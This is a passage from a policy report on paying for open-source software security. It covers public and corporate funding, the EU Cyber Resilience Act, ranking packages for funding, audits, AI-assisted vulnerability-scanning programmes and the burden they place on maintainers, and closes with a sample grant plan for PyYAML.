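**Government grants** can support work that no single company would pay for, such as maintaining an old library that thousands of programs use. Applicants propose the work, so grants suit projects whose maintainers know what they need and have somebody to write the proposal. Grants normally end after a few years, but a registry needs security staff for as long as it operates.

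**Procurement** means buying something specific, as the German fund does when it commissions a repair or an audit. The buyer can check the result before paying. Governments could also favour software suppliers that help maintain the open-source packages in their products, which would raise money from companies without creating a fund. OSI found no explicit credit in the Commission's proposals for code or money that bidders give to the projects they depend on. In *Evaluating the EU Open Source Strategy*, Benito Bethencourt (2026) criticises the proposed laws more generally for only encouraging open source, or not mentioning it, instead of requiring it.

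**Corporate donations** can arrive quickly and need little paperwork, but they depend on a few donors, who can stop when profits fall or priorities change. The Commission is concerned that American and Chinese technology companies provide a massive share of the money and labour behind open-source foundations. A company can reduce this risk for a project by committing for several years and letting the recipient decide how to spend the money.

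**Registry charges** would make heavy commercial users pay for what they use. In September 2025 the organisations behind PyPI, Maven Central (the main registry for Java) and other registries signed a joint statement, *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, which suggested paid tiers for heavy use while keeping ordinary access free. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, found that 1% of internet addresses account for more than 80% of the registry's traffic. Charging the users behind those addresses would take some care, because one address can belong to a cloud service with thousands of small customers.

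As a rough illustration, a charge of a tenth of a cent per install would raise $780,000 to $1 million a year from LiteLLM alone, based on its usual 15 to 20 million installs a week, if nobody changed their behaviour. But heavy users would set up internal mirrors to avoid the charge. This would cut the registry's income, along with its traffic and bandwidth costs, and give those users a place to enforce a cooldown. LiteLLM's maintainers would get nothing unless the registry shared the money, and sharing it by download count would reward projects for wasteful traffic.

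**Legal duties** on companies that sell software make insecure components more expensive for them, which gives them a reason to pay for better ones. The duties don't raise any money directly. The EU has gone furthest in imposing them.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of "products with digital elements", which include devices and software. It applies to products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that web services are generally outside the law's scope. The Act therefore covers a desktop application that an AI company sells in the EU, but may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

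The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer has to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. TechTarget counts the introduction of malicious code as a severe incident. The deadlines below are from The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

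| Event | Early warning | Full notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 24 hours after learning of it | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Severe incident | 24 hours after learning of it | 72 hours | One month |

Suppose a company had sold a desktop assistant in the EU containing the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, and learned of this at 13:00 UTC on 21 October. It would have had to send an early warning by 13:00 the next day and a full notification by 13:00 on 24 October. It could hardly have met those deadlines without an inventory showing which of its products contained LiteLLM.

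Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will have to check the components they use, including open-source ones, keep an SBOM, and provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it and share the code of any fix it writes. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

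The Act treats open-source foundations more lightly. It calls them "stewards" if they provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to write and follow a policy that promotes secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with the authorities. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they take part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

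Volunteers had feared that the Act would make them liable for code they gave away. Fermigier reports that the final text and the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 spare individual contributors and projects that don't make money from their software. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it.

It is too early to know whether the Act will bring money to open-source projects. Manufacturers can meet their duties by paying a project's maintainers, but they can also assign their own engineers or remove the package. OSI hopes that stewards will be able to sell security attestations, which are statements that a project meets certain security requirements and would save manufacturers some checking. By September 2026 the EU had no attestation scheme in operation and had not published the harmonised standards that manufacturers could follow to show compliance.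 *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a warning from OpenSSF that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unprepared for it.

### Arguments over public money

The main argument for public money is that a tax could fund the second engineer in the example of the 1,000 companies, because users can't avoid a tax by waiting for others to pay. Governments also use this software, and the European Commission was among the victims of the Trivy attack. If public funds cover part of the cost, open-source foundations also depend less on the few companies that now support them.

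Because open-source packages help make AI companies rich, charging PyPI's heavy commercial users seems fairer than a general tax, if the registry can do it without driving away students and volunteers. The case for public money is strongest for small libraries deep in the dependency tree, where charges work less well because users may not know they depend on these libraries.

**Political conditions.** The PSF's experience shows that a government can use a security grant to control unrelated parts of an organisation. One participant in the PSF's forum discussion suggested creating a separate, purely technical foundation that could accept such money. Another replied that the same restrictions could make it risky for that foundation to work with the PSF. The German model offers better protection, since a contract for a specific repair gives the government less reason to regulate everything else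 the supplier does. The European Commission also has political aims. It wants open source to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and it seeks projects relevant to EU countries for its pilot. Having several funders is the best protection, because a project can then refuse one and survive.

**Displacement of private money.** If a government gives a project €1 million and companies respond by cutting €600,000, the project gains only €400,000. The PSF case gives some reason to worry about this, because Anthropic paid for much the same work that the NSF had offered to fund, and might not have done so if the NSF had already paid. But public and private money can also work together. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PyPI's second security audit, and Alpha-Omega's money paid the engineer who fixed what it found, according to Fiedler's *The Python Package Index has Completed its Second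 Audit*. Two cases can't settle how much displacement occurs. A public fund can limit it by choosing work that companies have neglected for years, or by offering money only if companies match it.

Government grants can be slow. Nine months after applying, the PSF still had not received any money. It was the PSF's first application for government funding, and its statement, reposted by Pam (2025), describes a steep learning curve for a small team. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paused applications while it became independent and revised its process, though it kept supporting projects it had already chosen. Public money is therefore a poor way to respond to an attack like the one on LiteLLM. Emergencies need a reserve that can be spent within days, which companies are better placed to provide. Public money suits salaries and long repairs, where a delay of some months matters less than knowing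 that the money will last.

Some volunteer maintainers write software for pleasure, and a contract would turn it into a second job with deadlines and reports. They can decline to apply for funding, but a funder may still pay a security company to examine their code, which leaves them with an unrequested list of flaws to fix unpaid. A considerate funder asks first and pays for the repairs as well as the search. A foundation can handle the contract and paperwork, so the maintainer only has to review the changes.

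If a maintainer still says no, users have to respect that, but they can pay somebody to maintain a separate copy, known as a fork. The Commission wants its maintenance instrument to make this possible in Europe. A fork is expensive because its owners have to find new maintainers and persuade users to switch. It also creates a new package name that every user has to check.

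## Choosing what to fund and judging the results

Funders can't support every package that AI developers use, so they have to choose a few projects, decide what kind of work to pay for on each, and later find out whether that work made anyone safer.

### Ranking projects

A funder needs to know five things about a project:

- **Reach:** how many machines install the package, including as a transitive dependency.
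- **Access:** what the code handles. A malicious release of any package runs with the user's permissions, so this matters mainly for vulnerabilities. A mistake in code that carries passwords is more dangerous than one in code that formats dates.
- **Maintainers:** how many people could check a report and publish a fix this week.
- **Release pipeline:** whether one stolen credential would be enough to publish a release.
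- **Other money:** whether a company or another fund already pays for the same work.

How widely a package is used and what it can access determine how much harm a failure could do. A failure is more likely if the package has too few maintainers or a weak pipeline. Existing funding also matters, because a second grant for the same work usually achieves less than the first.

A package's reach is hard to measure because much of the software that uses it is private. *The Code the World Depends On* (2024) found that only 22.2% of the technology companies it studied published a list of the open-source packages they depend on.

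The best-known ranking tool is the criticality score from OpenSSF, the group behind Scorecard. It combines signals such as a project's age, its recent commits and releases, its number of contributors, and how often other projects mention it. On its scale from 0 to 1, a project with 500 contributors scores over 0.1 higher than an otherwise identical project with one. A funder looking for overworked maintainers would need fewer contributors to raise the score. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a free service that searches open-source projects for flaws, uses the score as one factor in deciding which projects to admit. The score suits this purpose because busy projects are more likely to have people who can deal with the results.

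Other scores have different faults. Scorecard's "Maintained" check gives its top mark to projects with at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites earlier research in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0. Some of those packages are abandoned and others are finished, but both kinds get the same score. *DCI* (2026) proposes a rival index, which had a correlation of only 0.396 with Scorecard across 92 popular PyPI packages, so a funder could get quite different lists from the two. People can also fake popularity, and *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) analyses how much effort that takes.

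### Five packages ranked

The table ranks five packages that AI developers use. Each package gets 1 to 3 points per column. More points mean a stronger case for funding, and an unknown answer gets 2. The total is the product of the column scores, so a package needs high scores in several columns to reach the top. The scores are judgements, so a funder should check them with the maintainers.

| Package | Reach | Access | Too few maintainers | Weak pipeline | Lack of other money | Total |
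|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyYAML | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| aiohttp | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| urllib3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| LiteLLM | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| num2words | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

PyYAML reads configuration files for transformers and many other packages. It had one release a year from 2023 to 2025, which suggests that nobody has much time to maintain it. Aiohttp and urllib3 handle web requests, which often contain passwords or keys. Both use Trusted Publishing, and urllib3 has also had an outside audit. LiteLLM's pipeline published malware in October, but the company behind it has paying customers and should pay for the fix from its revenue.

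PyYAML's lead depends on whether its pipeline is sound and whether somebody else is already paying for the work, neither of which is known. If both are true, its total would fall to 18, level with urllib3 and LiteLLM. Talking to its maintainers for an hour would therefore improve the ranking more than refining the formula.

### Staff and audits

Registry staff protect every package at once. At PyPI, Mike Fiedler, whose salary Alpha-Omega pays, handles malware reports with help from a few volunteers. Larson counted more than 2,800 such reports in about a year, or roughly 12 per working day. Staff can also respond to attacks that nobody planned for. On 26 July 2025, attackers sent maintainers to a copy of PyPI's login page at pypj.org. Four maintainers signed in, and the attackers published two malicious versions of num2words. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*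 (Hopper, 2026) reports that PyPI had a detector for such phishing sites running two days later.

Funding an audit typically buys a few weeks of outside review. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PyPI's second audit, which took Trail of Bits six weeks. *PyPI Warehouse* (Trail of Bits, 2026) lists 14 findings: two of high severity, one medium, seven low and four informational. PyPI fixed 12 and chose to leave the other two unfixed for now.

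Both high-severity flaws could have given the wrong people control of packages. One let any member of an organisation on PyPI invite a new owner. The other could let teams keep their access to a project after it moved to another organisation, and the new owners couldn't see this. Fiedler reports that, according to PyPI's records, no past transfer had left such access behind.

One of the accepted findings affects anyone who scans packages. PyPI stores both the dependencies a publisher declares at upload and those listed inside the wheel, but never compares the two lists. Pip uses the list inside the wheel, while some security tools read the declared one, so an attacker could add a dependency that pip installs and those tools miss. PyPI did not fix this because doing so would change a core part of how it handles uploads. Until it does, a company's scanner should read the list inside the wheel.

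The auditors also wrote a code search that finds other cases of the invitation flaw. PyPI can run it on every future change, so this part of the audit should stay useful after the auditors leave.

Counting findings is a poor way to judge an audit. PyPI's first audit, which the Open Technology Fund paid for in 2023, produced 18 findings, according to PyPI's *Security Audit Remediation* (2023). A second audit of the same code produced 14, but the drop doesn't show that PyPI became safer, because the second audit was shorter and narrower.

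A code audit protects a project from only some kinds of attack. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit its server and fixed several flaws. The October attackers got in with a leaked key and an owner's token, which an audit of the server's code would not have looked for. A funder should ask auditors to examine the release pipeline too, as 7ASecurity (2026) did when it audited urllib3 and two related packages. It found nine issues with security impact in the projects' first penetration test.

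### Pipelines, rewrites and bounties

Securing a release pipeline is cheap compared with most audits. Within a few days, a project can delete old publishing tokens, narrow the permissions of the rest and require a second person to approve releases. This is probably the best work to fund first for a widely used package with a weak pipeline, since most of the 2026 attacks whose cause is known involved stolen credentials.

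Rewriting risky code costs far more. The usual candidates are C programs that read files or messages from strangers, because a small mistake there can let an attacker write outside the memory set aside for the data. Languages such as Rust prevent most such mistakes. However, a rewrite can introduce new bugs, and it does not protect against a malicious release. It makes the most sense for a small, stable component with a long history of memory errors.

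Bug bounties pay outsiders only for the valid flaws they report. LiteLLM started one after the March attack and received the report of its dangerous database flaw through it in April. A project with a bounty still needs someone to sort the good reports from the bad and write the fixes.

### AI searches and the work they create

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find, so most of the work is now in checking and fixing them. Two large programmes divide this work differently.

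Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, gives each project an engineer for a week. The engineer uses OpenAI's models to search for flaws, checks the results and writes fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week covered 19 projects and produced 64 proposed changes, 37 of which maintainers had accepted. At python.org, the engineers added an automatic check of the release jobs and fixed everything it flagged. Aiohttp's maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the reports.

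By November 2026 the programme covered 72 codebases, including LiteLLM's. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 issues reported, 679 patches written and 472 accepted. So even with engineers assigned to write patches, two thirds of the issues had none. The page also quotes delighted maintainers, one of whom credits the programme with finding nine new vulnerabilities in four days, a year after an ordinary audit. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, so they are weaker evidence than the number of accepted patches.

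Anthropic's Project Glasswing works on a larger scale. The company announced it on 7 April 2026, committing up to $100 million in usage credits so that software makers and maintainers could search their code with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. The table compares its totals in May, from Openwall (2026) and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), with those on its disclosure dashboard in November.

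| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that were patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Maintainers patched about 98 a month over this period. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, though some are duplicates or false alarms that need no patch.

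Critics use a lower figure for fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 in a public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and projects usually publish a vulnerability once they have a fix.

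VulnCheck's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. The ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which somebody had to read the reports to discover. Anthropic states that 94.2% of the findings its outside reviewers checked were real, but that figure includes flaws that other people had already reported and ones that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also doesn't cover the 3,225 findings that went to maintainers without that check.

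Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 unchecked reports and examined 34, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor ones, and nine still awaited a verdict. If checking a report takes two hours and fixing a real flaw takes eight, the 25 decided reports would have taken 50 hours to check and the six flaws 48 hours to fix, so about half the work would have been checking. Reports on other projects may contain a larger share of real flaws, since people have already searched curl's code very thoroughly.

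Anthropic acknowledges in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its vulnerability reports have strained maintainers. Some asked it in May to slow down, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By October, Anthropic's reviewers had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 findings. OSS Scanner sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, without waiting for that review. Anthropic recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

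The opposite approach is to send maintainers far fewer reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This is better for a small volunteer project because the funder's staff do the sorting. Anyone who pays for an AI search should also stop it when unread reports pile up.

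### Whether funding lowers risk

One study, *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), has compared projects funded by the German Sovereign Tech Fund with a credible estimate of how active they would have been without the money. It used generalized synthetic control, a method that derives this estimate from the histories of unfunded projects and subtracts it from the funded projects' actual activity.

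Funding led to more proposed and accepted code changes and more new issues, but it had no significant effect on releases, contributors or closed issues. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund, which makes the unflattering results more believable. The extra activity could make a project safer, but it could also consist of new features with new flaws.

Surveys suggest that paid maintainers tend to have better security habits. In Tidelift's 2024 survey of maintainers, 60% were unpaid, and the paid ones were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift's business was paying maintainers on behalf of companies, so it had an interest in this result. The difference may also arise because successful projects attract both money and careful people. The research on Scorecard found only a weak link between such practices and fewer vulnerabilities.

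Measuring harm directly is much harder, because attackers compromise only a small share of packages. If 1% of popular packages had a malicious release each year and funding halved that rate, a study would need about 4,700 funded packages and as many unfunded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The Sovereign Tech Fund and Alpha-Omega have together made well under 200 awards.

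The number of flaws fixed isn't enough to settle the question either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The others may have been fixed in time, or attackers might never have bothered with most of them. Fixing a flaw is worth something in both cases, but much more in the first.

A randomised trial could answer smaller questions. Patch the Planet has a waiting list, so Trail of Bits could draw lots, at almost no cost, to decide which suitable projects go first. After six months it could compare how quickly the early and late groups fixed serious flaws, and how many projects in each group still had a publishing token that a thief could use. This would be stronger evidence than any programme has produced so far.

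### A grant specification for PyYAML

Suppose a funder has $150,000 and PyYAML's maintainers want the help. The grant could run for 18 months, followed by two years of upkeep. The amounts are illustrative.

| Deliverable | Budget | How the funder checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' time to assess reports and write fixes, about eight hours a week | $60,000 | The project shares the dates of each report, verdict and fix |
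| An outside review of the code and release pipeline, with a public report | $50,000 | Within 90 days, the reviewers confirm each serious fix or publish the reason for leaving the flaw |
| Trusted Publishing, no old tokens, two people's approval for each release, and an alert to both if anyone turns that rule off | $10,000 | One maintainer tries to publish a harmless version alone on PyPI's test site and fails |
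| Upkeep for two years after the grant, about three hours a week | $30,000 | A backup maintainer publishes one release a year without help |

The funder should set aside the upkeep money at the start, because a project whose funding ends all at once may also lose the person who understands the new pipeline. The project needs the backup maintainer for the same reason. If the funder also arranges AI searches, its own staff should check every finding before reporting it, and should send no new reports while ten are awaiting a decision.

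Four measures would show whether the grant is working: the median time from a report to a verdict, the median time from a confirmed serious flaw to a released fix, the number of reports older than 30 days, and the share of downloads that go to a fixed version a month after its release. PyPI's public download statistics supply the last. The funder should not count commits or flaws found, since a project can raise both without making anyone safer.

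The funder needs the same figures for the six months before the grant, and for two or three similar packages that it isn't funding. If better AI tools cut the time to a fix everywhere, PyYAML's figures would improve even without the grant, and the funder would see a similar improvement in the other packages.
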